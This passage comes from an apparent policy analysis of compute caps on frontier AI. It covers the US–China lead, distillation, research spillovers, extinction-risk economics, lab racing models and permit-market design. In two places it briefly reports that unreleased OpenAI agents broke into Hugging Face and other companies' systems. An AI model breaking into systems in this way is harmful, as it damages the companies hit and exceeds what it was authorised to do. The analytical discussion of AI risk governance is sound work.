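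In a December 2026 article, ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. It compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. Chinese labs can distill American models, copy methods that American labs have shown to work, buy training data and practice tasks after the price has fallen, and benefit from leaks or theft. If American labs slowed down, there would be less of all of these for Chinese labs to use.

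The larger figure comes mostly from IFP, which estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs. IFP calculates that this alone should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months. The 13 months is consistent with the growth rates given earlier. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and an advantage of *R* times gives a lead of 12 × ln *R* / ln 12 months. Other estimates of the compute advantage imply quite different leads.

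| Estimated US advantage in compute | Lead that compute alone would give | Left for copying to explain, if the actual lead is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times (IFP) | 13.4 months | 6.4 months |
| 9 times (Parrack) | 10.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 7 times (Wang) | 9.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 3.5 times (Parrack, one leading lab against another) | 6.0 months | none |

The last row matters because individual labs, not countries, train frontier models. When individual labs are compared, Chinese developers are about where their chips would put them, which leaves nothing for copying to explain. ChinaTalk also suggests that the true American lead is about two months longer than release dates indicate, because American labs often keep their best models private for months. A longer lead would also leave less for copying to explain.

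The evidence on distillation points the other way. If Epoch AI's "several-fold" saving in compute means three to five times, it would be worth five to eight months at the same growth rates. That fits IFP's estimate, but both rely partly on the same experiments with DeepSeek-R1, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems. In a post on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic also claims that Chinese labs keep up only through talent, loopholes in the export controls and distillation. Anthropic is not neutral, since it sells the models that others are copying. Chinese labs very probably gain something from American work, but the estimate of six months is closer to a plausible guess than to a measurement.

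### How long a slower leader would stay ahead

The time before a lead disappears depends on the difference between two speeds. If the lead is *L* months, the American labs move at a fraction *s* of their former speed and the Chinese labs at a fraction *c*, the lead lasts *L*/(*c* − *s*) months. With a lead of seven months, this gives:

| | China keeps its speed | China slows to three-quarters | China slows to half |
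|---|---|---|---|
| US stops | 7 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| US slows to half speed | 14 months | 28 months | lead lasts |
| US slows to three-quarters | 28 months | lead lasts | lead grows |

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. Given an American lead of four to eight months, this implies that Chinese labs would move at about half speed without new American work to follow. The Project concludes that slowing domestic development could provide at most about a year of extra time unless China also regulated its labs, which it thinks possible.

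If American labs paused, Chinese labs might not slow down at once. They could still learn from American advances they had not yet matched, and would run out of these only as they approached the frontier. They also have strong researchers, since people of Chinese origin make up more than half of the world's top AI researchers by one common measure. A seven-month American lead could therefore shrink quickly at first.

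Blocking distillation would help to preserve the American lead over Chinese labs. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, the lead should grow, but Chinese labs would also depend less on the pace of American releases, so a later American slowdown would slow them less. A government therefore cannot add the full benefit of blocking distillation to the full slowdown it would otherwise expect in Chinese labs.

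How much lead American labs would lose also depends on the form of the cap. At the growth rates used above, a share cap that halved the compute for frontier training would shorten their lead once, by about 3.3 months, because the permitted amount would keep growing with their total compute. A cap that fixed the total would shorten it by 6.7 months every year, because their progress would come only from algorithms while Chinese compute continued to grow. A seven-month lead would then last about a year if China continued at full speed. Both figures leave out the harm a cap does to research on algorithms, so the real losses would be larger.

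Parrack is more optimistic because the United States has so much compute to spare. If the United States had nine times China's compute and China put half of its own into research, the United States could match that amount and have about 17 times as much as China left for other uses. The AI Futures Project's floors, which leave 5% for capability research, would nearly match it, since 5% of the American supply would equal 45% of China's. But several competing labs would have to divide the American share, while China could pool its compute in one project.

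American labs also lose time to their own accidents. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks or months, so a steadier pace might slow progress less than it seems. Labs would then have a reason not to race even without a regulator, though rivalry may stop any one of them from slowing down.

The AI Futures Project proposes letting American labs speed up again if China comes close to overtaking them. The government would have to notice in time, and estimates of the current gap already differ by several months. This safeguard would also work poorly if AI had begun to improve itself quickly, because a lead of a few weeks might then matter more than a one-year lead does now. Epoch AI expects such self-improvement to favour labs with more compute, and strict limits on capability research would remove part of that advantage.

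### Whether safety standards and release delays leak less

A direct safety standard can move development to the same foreign labs and open models as a compute cap. A six-month delay to an American model would help Chinese labs as much under a risk ceiling as under a compute cap. But a risk ceiling, unlike a compute cap, sometimes lets a lab comply without delay by improving its safeguards.

Standards can also reach some foreign products that a compute cap can't. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that put models on the European market, wherever they train them. A compute cap limits development on domestic chips or by domestic companies, so it doesn't cover foreign models that domestic customers use. Neither rule can do much about weights that people have already downloaded.

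Some standards, such as those for security, reduce leakage. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if another state can take it by stealing weights or research secrets. The AI Futures Project thinks American labs could end up further ahead at the most dangerous levels of capability if they slowed down while improving their security. IFP therefore recommends common security guidelines for model weights, tighter chip controls and action against distillation. It also wants pacing policies that do not systematically disadvantage more cautious countries.

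Release delays would probably reduce the American lead the least. ChinaTalk considers a rule that lets labs keep building models but delays each release by six months for more testing. Chinese labs would wait six months longer for new models to learn from, while American labs continued at full speed. If following American work saves Chinese labs about six months, the relative balance might barely change, and the true lead could grow. A compute cap, by contrast, would reduce the lead somewhat even if it also slowed the labs that are behind.

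The cap proposals often keep models easier to access. A 70% floor for customers would guarantee plenty of public access, which would also let distillers query the models. Under the nine-month wait, a Chinese lab outside the rule could learn from a newly released model while the model's American developer was still waiting to use it for AI research.

A release delay does not slow the development of capabilities. It protects the public from a badly tested product but does nothing about what an unreleased model might do inside the lab. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were unreleased models. A government could combine a release delay with a limit on compute, as ChinaTalk suggests, so that the delay preserved some of the lead that the limit would otherwise lose. Customers would then wait longer for new models, because of both slower development and the release delay.

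## What research and services a cap gives up

Leakage reduces the benefit of a cap, but even a cap that nobody could escape would stop work that people value. Critics think this loss is large because much of the value of research goes to people who don't pay for it. A lab that publishes a better training method helps its rivals, and a company that uses AI to find a drug passes much of the gain on to patients. Labs consider only what they can charge for, so they already do less research than would be best for everyone, and a cap reduces that amount further.

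### Why the market may already supply too little research

Economists have estimated how much more research is worth to society than to the company that pays for it. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, estimated that the social return on research by American companies was at least twice the private return, even after allowing for the business that innovators take from their rivals. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created.

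Benefits of this size can reverse the case for a cap. In the earlier example, each of a hypothetical lab's 100 units of compute caused 3 in expected harm to outsiders, and cutting 30 units brought a net gain of 45. If each unit also produces research worth 10 to people outside the lab, the same cut loses 300 in research benefits and leaves society 255 worse off. The government should then subsidise the lab's compute, unless each unit causes more than 10 in harm.

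However, both estimates describe research in general, most of which could not cause a catastrophe. Discoveries that make AI models stronger also spread to careless developers, so the benefit and the harm to outsiders can grow together. The chips also remain available for other uses, so if a lab moves 30 units from research to customers, society loses only the difference in value between the two uses.

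Joshua Levine makes the critics' case in terms of opportunity cost in a June 2025 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He writes that the short-run costs of regulation are administration and forgone output, while the long-run costs are the products and discoveries that never appear, which are easy to overlook. His evidence is mostly a comparison with Europe. The seven largest American technology companies are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the European Union, a gap he attributes to Europe's precautionary rules. This is weak evidence, since Europe also differs in its capital markets, its languages and much else. Levine is also writing about state and local rules, not compute caps.

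In *Compounding Intelligence*, a study for the Mercatus Center, Qureshi (2024) compares AI to nuclear energy. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, he writes, American regulators approved no new reactors until 2012. Innovation stalled for decades, while the danger of nuclear war remained. He concludes that onerous rules on AI would fail a cost-benefit test because the benefits are already concrete and the harms still speculative. He accepts disclosure rules for large training runs and identity checks on the customers of large data centres, so he objects to caps and licences more than to compute thresholds.

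The harms were less speculative two years later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems. The nuclear example also partly supports acting early, because the freeze he describes followed an accident. IFP fears that if AI causes serious harm before the government has a plan, public pressure could similarly lead to a measure as blunt as a ban on new data centres, which would stop harmless work as well as dangerous work.

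### Services today, better models later, and everyone else's research

Depending on its design, a cap can reduce the services customers get now, delay better models, or make compute too expensive for universities and small firms.

| What the cap limits | Services today | Arrival of better models | Universities and small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research at frontier labs, including through a customer floor | Same or larger | Later | Little affected, and AI services may become cheaper |
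| Size of a single training run | Same | Later, if they need larger runs | Little affected below the limit |
| Inference for customers | Smaller | Same or sooner | Pay more for AI services |
| All compute in the country | Smaller | Later | Pay more for compute and services, unless exempt |

An inference cap immediately cuts services and frees chips for research. Gan assumes that the monthly value of AI services rises with the square root of the compute used to provide them, because people prioritize their most valuable requests. Under this assumption, halving the compute used to serve customers would cut that value by 29%.

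A cap on capability research has almost the opposite effect. In Gan's simulation of compute floors, capability research falls from 50% of compute to 7.7%, safety research rises from 5% to 25%, and customer services rise from 45% to 67.3%. Services are worth 22% more at first, but their quality then improves more slowly. Under Gan's assumptions, customers are better off than without the floors for only about 11 months, so a government that judged the policy after six months would see only its benefits. By month 18, customers would get less than half the value they would otherwise have had.

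The third loss is easiest to see in a permit market. Suppose a university project is worth 5 to the university and 50 to everybody else, while a lab would pay 30 for the same compute. The lab gets the permit, although the university would have put it to better use. A government could avoid this by exempting small users, reserving some permits for public research, or providing the compute itself. The United States and Britain run public computing programmes for AI researchers, though these would need permits if a national cap covered them. Exempting small users would give large developers another reason to split up their work.

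Inspection and paperwork also cost a small organisation more, relative to its size, than a large one. Levine expects complicated AI rules to favour companies that already have legal and compliance teams. This uneven burden is a reason to apply a cap only to the largest labs, but MIRI's draft treaty would also cover clusters of the size universities run.

IFP proposes five tests for choosing policies while the risks remain uncertain. A policy should target only AI development that could do serious and irreversible harm. It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up. It should cost little, or bring other benefits, even if the risks turn out to be small. It should not put cautious labs and countries at a disadvantage, and it should not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

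A cap on all compute fails at least the first three tests. A cap on capability research does better on the second, because the freed chips can serve customers or run scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But it does badly on the third if it applies before anyone has shown that the research is dangerous. IFP would therefore set danger thresholds for automated AI research in advance and encourage labs to move compute elsewhere only once they cross one, though it doesn't recommend committing to any such plan yet. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of the same work, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the disadvantages.

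### How much a cut in compute slows research

Cutting research compute slows research less than proportionally, because labs drop their least promising experiments first. Gan measures this effect with an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which research speeds up when its compute rises by 1%. If the elasticity is *e*, cutting research's share of compute from 50% to 7.7% slows research by a factor of (50/7.7)^*e*. With an elasticity of one half, this 6.5-fold cut makes research about 2.5 times slower.

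The delay also depends on how fast the lab's total compute grows. In Gan's scenario it doubles every six months, and a lab without a cap takes the AI Futures Project's 18 months to get from automated coding to the final milestone, AI that outperforms top experts. Applying Gan's formula with other elasticities gives:

| Elasticity | Research slows by a factor of | Months to the final milestone (18 without a cap) |
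|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 4.1 | 32 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 33 |

The delay varies much less than the slowdown because the lab keeps adding chips. After about 16 months, 7.7% of the lab's compute equals 50% of what it had at the start. A capped lab therefore never falls more than about 16 months behind, whatever the elasticity.

A fixed total gives no such relief. With an elasticity of one half, even freezing research compute at its starting amount would lengthen the 18 months to almost 32 months. Freezing it at 7.7% of the lab's initial compute would lengthen them to nearly seven years. People who worry about lost research should therefore object much more to a fixed total than to a share cap that is equally strict on its first day.

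The evidence on the elasticity is thin. Gan's value of one half is only an illustration. Parrack's figures on compute and research speed imply almost the same value, but they are one analyst's estimate. The true value could be lower if researchers' ideas are the main limit on progress, or higher if important discoveries appear only in large experiments. It will probably rise as AI takes over more of the research, because a compute shortage will then hold back the AI researchers as well as their experiments.

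Regulators also don't know how much compute labs now use for research. IFP says that disclosure rules mostly don't cover how companies divide compute between training, other research and customers. Qureshi wrote in 2024 that most AI compute went to running finished models, while Epoch AI says that most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments. Both could be right, since many companies run models without developing them. How much a cap slows research depends on the share of compute a lab uses for it now. With an elasticity of one half, cutting that share to 7.7% slows research about twofold if it starts at 30%, and almost threefold if it starts at 64%.

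### What the later models would have been worth

Much of the evidence about what the delayed models could do comes from the companies that sell them. According to IFP, Anthropic reported that its models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers given similar time. Anthropic's own tests also suggested that AI progress had accelerated with its recent models. Independent tests by Epoch AI showed no such acceleration as of August 2026, although METR's November report, based partly on company data, did find one. Even where the improvement is real, it shows that models are better at AI research, not that they would produce new medicines or make businesses more productive.

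Estimates for the whole economy are mostly forecasts. Levine cites projections by Goldman Sachs and other financial institutions that AI could raise world output by 2–10% within a few years, and calls them "incredibly bullish". World output is a little over $110 trillion a year, so delaying that entire gain by a year would cost roughly $2 trillion to $11 trillion. A cap on capability research would not delay all of it, because some of the gain would come from businesses learning to use existing models, which a customer floor would help them do.

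### Growth against the risk of extinction

Even reliable growth forecasts would not show how much risk people should accept for that growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023 working paper; published in a journal in 2024) studies this choice with a simple economic model. In the model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year of use, but each year also carries a chance that AI kills everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it.

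An extra year is worthwhile if the added consumption is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average consumption of about $40,000. At a 1% annual risk of extinction, the expected loss from one more year equals 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should continue. At a 2% risk, the loss is 12% and society should stop at once. The break-even risk is about 1.7% a year.

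Society's eventual stopping point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under log utility, which economists describe as a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. With a risk aversion of 2 or more, the value falls faster, and wealth cannot raise well-being above a fixed limit.

| Risk aversion | Years of AI growth at 1% annual risk | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk accepted | Choice at 2% annual risk |
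|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% | Stop at once |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | Stop at once |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | Stop at once |

In Jones's model, people with log utility would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. With a risk aversion of 2, even unlimited wealth would raise well-being by only a sixth, so nobody should accept more than a 14% chance of extinction to get it. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", and the model is useful for showing how much the conclusion depends on such choices.

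It also shows why people who agree on the facts may disagree about a cap. Jones told SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Income matters too, because poorer people gain more from extra consumption. With a risk aversion of 2, Jones's formula implies that someone with half the average American's consumption should accept an annual risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while someone with twice the average should accept less than 0.8%. A cap that suits rich countries could therefore prevent growth that people in poor countries would have accepted the risk to get, provided the growth would have reached them.

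Jones asks whether to keep using AI, whereas a cap usually only delays its benefits. Suppose AI would bring a small chance of extinction followed by a tenfold rise in consumption, and a cap would delay both by a year. Under log utility, a year of life is worth 6 years of today's consumption before the rise and 8.3 after it, so each person loses the equivalent of 2.3 years of today's consumption by waiting. Someone with 40 years left to live would lose the equivalent of about 332 years to extinction. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. With a risk aversion of 2, the threshold is about 0.3 points, and it would be lower still if people also cared about future generations.

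Both thresholds are far below some estimates of how much a delay could reduce risk. Anyone who believes the AI Futures Project's estimate that careful regulation could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% should accept a year's delay, whatever they assume about risk aversion. Someone who thinks a cap would lower the risk from 1% to 0.9% should reject it under either assumption. In this example, disagreement about risk matters far more than disagreement about how to value consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a preprint, also concludes that even unlikely catastrophes justify substantial investment in AI safety, but a government can fund safety research without a cap.

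The comparison changes if AI improves medicine. Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI lets them live longer, because the value of extra years of life falls more slowly than the value of extra consumption. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, almost 0.4% of people would die because of a year's delay, which is about the same as the threshold for a risk aversion of 2. Most of them would be old and have fewer years to lose, so the loss would be somewhat smaller than this figure suggests. It is still the strongest reason to worry about delay, but it depends on whether the capped research would have produced the medicine.

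### When waiting adds to the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slowing technology down may make extinction more likely. The discussion so far has assumed that people lose something from a delay but are safer for it.

Their argument is clearest when danger comes from living with a certain level of technology, which they call state risk. Suppose the present level carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year, and the next level would be safe. The total risk is about 5% if society takes ten years to get there, and almost 10% if it takes twenty. Stopping for good would be worst, because even a small annual risk eventually becomes a near-certainty. During an AI pause, nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and existing AI models would all remain dangerous.

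Some danger, called transition risk, comes from developing something new. If society must run ten experiments that each carry a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 5% whether they take ten years or twenty. Slowing down reduces this risk only if society uses the extra time to make the experiments safer or decides to skip some.

Growth can also make people more careful. As they get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk can then rise at first and fall later, even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last. In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

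These results apply to speeding up or slowing down all technology together, which is an important limit when judging a cap. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves with time, regardless of how fast other technology advances. The annual danger is the level of technology divided by (1 + *t*)², where *t* is the number of years from now. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the danger fades quickly enough that humanity has a 14% chance of surviving forever. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the danger fades too slowly and catastrophe is certain.

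A cap on capability research is closer to this example if safety research, medicine and defences against cyberattacks continue at full speed while the most dangerous work is delayed. A cap on all compute would slow those too, so society would have more time but less of the research that could make that time useful.

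## Whether the price of a permit reflects social value when labs are racing

The case for letting labs trade permits depends on a lab's bid measuring what compute is worth to society, which it doesn't do when labs are racing. A racing lab bids partly to provide better or cheaper services and partly for the chance to be first, and much of the winner's gain is its rivals' loss. The permit price reflects both motives, so compute goes to the highest bidder even if another lab would do more good with it.

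Labs do seem to feel this pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast for 80,000 Hours, adds that it may lose investors and its best researchers. Since 2025, she notes, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones. She also expects the pressure to grow, because a lab that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind its rivals, but could fall behind by several months' worth of research if the rivals' AI systems did all the research.

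### When part of a bid is for a rival's business

In the two-lab example, trading turned an equal split of 100 permits into 70 for A and 30 for B, at a price of 30. Suppose that 30 of each unit's value to A comes from business it takes from firms outside the trade. Society gains nothing from that 30, because other firms lose the same amount. A unit is then worth 70 − *q* to society if A uses it and still 60 − *q* if B does, so the best split is 55 for A and 45 for B.

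| Split (A/B) | Private gain to A and B over equal caps | Loss to other firms | Change in welfare | Shortfall from the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 (equal caps) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 55/45 (best) | 175 | 150 | +25 | 0 |
| 70/30 (trading) | 400 | 600 | −200 | 225 |

Trading still gives A and B a private gain of 400, but it lowers welfare by 200. A crude equal cap comes much closer to the best outcome.

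Trading would have raised welfare if A had taken less than 20 per unit from other firms. When the labs' value lines are equally steep, this limit is half the gap between their marginal values at the starting split. A regulator would struggle to apply this test because it can't observe the gap or how much of a bid reflects the business a lab expects to take from rivals.

The split is inefficient only because A has a stronger race motive than B. If each lab took 30 per unit from the other, 70/30 would be the best way to divide the 100 permits, and trading would do no harm. But a government that used the price to set the cap would then make a mistake. At a price of 30, it would expect one more permit to add 30 in value, when it would add nothing. Each lab would also be better off under the cap, because it would give up 450 of its own value and keep 900 that the other would have taken. A race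 motive can therefore strengthen the case for a cap even where it weakens the case for trading.

Bids can also be too low. Research by Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen suggests that in ordinary industries the knowledge that spreads to others is worth more than the business taken from rivals. In the working paper *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that the advantage of being first can make firms deploy AI too early, but that a firm may also wait too long because it hopes to learn from its rivals' experiments. Taking business from a rival can benefit society if the rival would have been reckless. A government concerned only with national welfare would also not count business taken from Chinese labs as a loss.

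### Bidding in a race that everyone would rather avoid

A lab may pay for compute even when it expects the race to do more harm than good. The working paper *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

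Suppose four labs could enter a race with a 30% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each of them 100. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 80. A lab that stays out while the others race expects to lose 30. If joining doesn't change the risk, it adds a one-in-four chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, which is worth 14. The lab would therefore pay up to 14 for the compute to enter. If all four join, they expect to lose 64 between them before paying for compute, whereas they would lose nothing if none of them raced. Each lab is still willing to bid for compute because it assumes the race will happen anyway.

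This result depends on a large reward for being first. It also comes from a model in which each firm chooses only once, so no firm can slow down on condition that the others do the same.

### How much of the race the prize explains

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure the race motive with an unrefereed simulation. Three labs each choose a fixed share of compute for capability research during the period between automated coding and AI that surpasses top experts. A catastrophe at any one lab destroys the value of all three, but each lab counts only its own loss, about a third of the total. The labs also compete for a prize worth half the industry's value. A lab that finishes a year before two equally advanced rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all finish together.

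| | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Labs count all the danger they add but still compete for the prize | 3.1% | about 37 | 33% |
| Speed no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule maximizes the labs' joint payoff | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but 39% if labs have already been made to count all the danger they add. The average of the two orders is 65%. These figures are based on a 75% risk at full speed, which is a judgment by the AI Futures Project. With a risk of 25%, the figures are 69%, 20% and 44%. The "over ninety percent" in Gan's abstract therefore applies to a very dangerous race in which the contest is removed first.

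The model can also be used to gauge how far a permit price could differ from social value. In the 75% case, finishing a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by 2.75%, before subtracting the lab's share of the danger. Receiving income sooner accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, and a better chance at the prize accounts for the other 2.5. About nine-tenths of what the lab would bid for extra speed therefore comes from its better chance at the prize. In the 25% case, the share is a little over half.

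But Gan assumes that racing labs devote half their compute to research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The simulation shows that labs need a powerful motive to go that fast if they believe the danger is so high. Labs might instead believe the danger is lower. When the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no contest strength produces the assumed racing speed, apparently because impatience alone would make labs go at least that fast. Gan's common rule is also based only on the labs' interests. It ignores the value of better AI to customers, which would favour more speed, and the risk to everyone else's lives, which would favour less.

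Publishing discoveries could directly reduce labs' motive to race. If every lab published its capability discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Their permit bids would then no longer include the value of winning the race. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some work private.

### When rivals slow down without a rule

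Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when profit-seeking firms would restrain themselves. In their preprint, two firms can each change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which is the level that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant fraction *g* of full speed. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own progress at a rate α and falls with its rival's progress at a smaller rate β.

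When the firms are level, each would bid up to α for a permit, although its progress raises their combined profit by only α − β. In several of the paper's examples, α is 2 and β is 1, so half of such a bid would reflect profit that its rival loses.

The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race beyond the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as an "effective hazard":

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), a firm earns more by racing than it would from permanent restraint by both, so restraint fails.
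- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, the firms may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

If the threshold rises at half of full speed, the two limits in these examples are 0.5 and 1. They differ by (1 − *g*)β, so the range between them exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. In that range, both firms would prefer to pace themselves but may still race. In one example, a firm with a small lead could wait at the safety threshold for its rival to catch up. If the rival then also slowed down, both would stay safe. If the rival kept racing, the leader would earn 1.5% less than by racing from the start, which is enough to deter it from waiting.

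Slow detection makes restraint harder to sustain. A firm that secretly races for a time *L* before its rival notices builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* and keeps it even if the rival then races too. In much of the middle range, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. With a constant hazard and the same example values, it can survive a delay about three times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.7. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay by reporting progress on unreleased models. A public register of compute permits would also help a little, but it would not reveal better algorithms.

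*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same economists, studies firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. Each firm may keep going in the hope that the other will stop first. If firms quickly learn when a rival has stopped, the remaining firm soon stops too and gains only a small lead, so neither has much reason to hold out.

Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. If one of the three labs adopted the common-rule share on its own, its rivals would cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%. The fall in risk would be only 27% as large as if the rule bound all three. But labs in Gan's model choose their shares only once, so they cannot threaten to resume racing if another lab cheats. Fudenberg and Koh allow such threats, but they consider only two firms and assume that both know where the safety threshold is. Labs would probably find it harder to agree that somebody had cheated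 if there were more of them and they disagreed about the danger.

### A market with few buyers

The permit argument also assumes that no buyer is large enough to influence the price. The sulphur market began with 110 plants, whereas a market in frontier compute might have half a dozen large buyers. Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, studied a permit market with one dominant firm. That firm keeps the price low by buying too few permits if it is a buyer, or keeps it high by selling too few if it is a seller. Trading therefore minimises total cost only if the government happens to give the dominant firm exactly as many permits as it will use.

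To see the size of the effect, suppose A is a single large lab and B represents many small labs that take the permit price as given. The example leaves out the race motive for now.

| Free permits given to A | Permits A uses after trading | Extra loss compared with a competitive market |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 544 |
| 50 | 63 | 44 |
| 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 100 | 80 | 100 |

When a buyer has market power, the starting allocation of permits affects where the compute ends up, but in a competitive market it would not. Market power can also offset the race motive. If A takes 30 per unit from outside firms, the best split is 55/45. A dominant buyer that stops at 63 then does less damage than a competitive buyer that buys up to 70.

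That offset disappears if A wants to keep permits away from its competitors. Misiolek and Elder (1989), in *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights*, show that a dominant firm may buy extra permits for this purpose. A race gives a lab another reason to do so, because when the total number of permits is fixed, every permit it buys is one a rival can't use to catch up.

Suppose an incumbent earns 100 as the only seller, and a new firm needs 10 permits to enter. After entry, each firm would earn 35 and customers would gain 50, so total welfare would rise by 20. But the incumbent would pay up to 65 to keep the new firm out, while the new firm would pay at most 35 to get in. The incumbent would therefore win the permits and could leave them unused. This is less likely with several incumbents. If three of them each stood to lose 22, none would outbid the new firm on its own, and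 each would prefer that another paid, so they would have to act together to block entry.

Free permits based on past use would favour incumbents further, because a new lab would have to buy permits that the others received for free. Hintermann (2011), in *Market Power, Permit Allocation and Efficiency in Emission Permit Markets*, shows that adjusting the free allocation alone cannot make the outcome efficient when a firm has power in both the permit market and the market for its products. Such a firm may push up the permit price even if it received fewer permits than it would use under competition.

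Liski and Montero (2005), however, found no evidence of market power in the US market for sulphur dioxide permits. In their model of permits that firms can save for later, a large firm gains market power only if its share of the initial stock exceeds a critical level. A compute regulator could limit each lab's holdings, but with only five equal buyers, each would still have a fifth of the market.

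### Whether a cap creates a cartel

Some critics think the real purpose of a slowdown is to restrict competition. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an October 2026 opinion article in The American Conservative, argues that Amodei's proposals would protect Anthropic and other established labs. These labs could spend less on training without fear that a newcomer would overtake them, while costly rules would keep newcomers out. The article also objects to his request for a narrow antitrust exemption so that labs can discuss safety.

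In the racing models, labs profit from slowing down together, which supports part of this charge. But UChicago Harris reports that a firm may sincerely want common rules because they relieve it of the pressure to sacrifice safety, so profit from a slowdown is poor evidence of motive. The effect on customers is more informative. An ordinary cartel cuts output to raise prices, whereas a cap on capability research can at first expand services. Gan cautions, however, that a model without prices can't show whether customers gain overall. Gan thinks the results support treating research limits and safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but they do not prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

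Monitoring is a problem because quick detection of violations can sustain a cartel as well as a safety agreement. The American Conservative compares Amodei's plan to the publication of railway rates, which it says helped a cartel catch members that cut their prices. Ideally, evaluators inside labs would give regulators what they need to judge capability and safety without passing commercial plans to competitors.

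Auctioning the permits would meet much of the objection that a cap creates a cartel. If labs A and B each take 30 per unit from the other, a cap with free permits leaves them 900 better off in total. If the government instead auctions all 100 permits at 30, it collects 3,000 and the labs are 2,100 worse off. Labs that wanted a cartel would therefore lobby for free permits. The government could also hold auctions often, let unused permits expire, limit how many any lab may hold, and reserve some for new firms. If unused permits expired, a lab that hoarded them would have to buy more at every auction.

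But opening the market may make the race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding firms increases the risk even when total resources are fixed, as they would be under a total cap. They also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can make it safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number and riskier when there are more. Dziuda therefore suggests that government might limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, which would create the concentrated industry that critics of pacing fear.

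In Gan's model, too, labs devote more of their compute to capability research as more of them race. The share is 11% with two labs, 50% with three, and 95% with four. But each additional lab brings its own compute, so a cap on the industry's total should restrain the increase.

### Whether safety standards favour incumbents too

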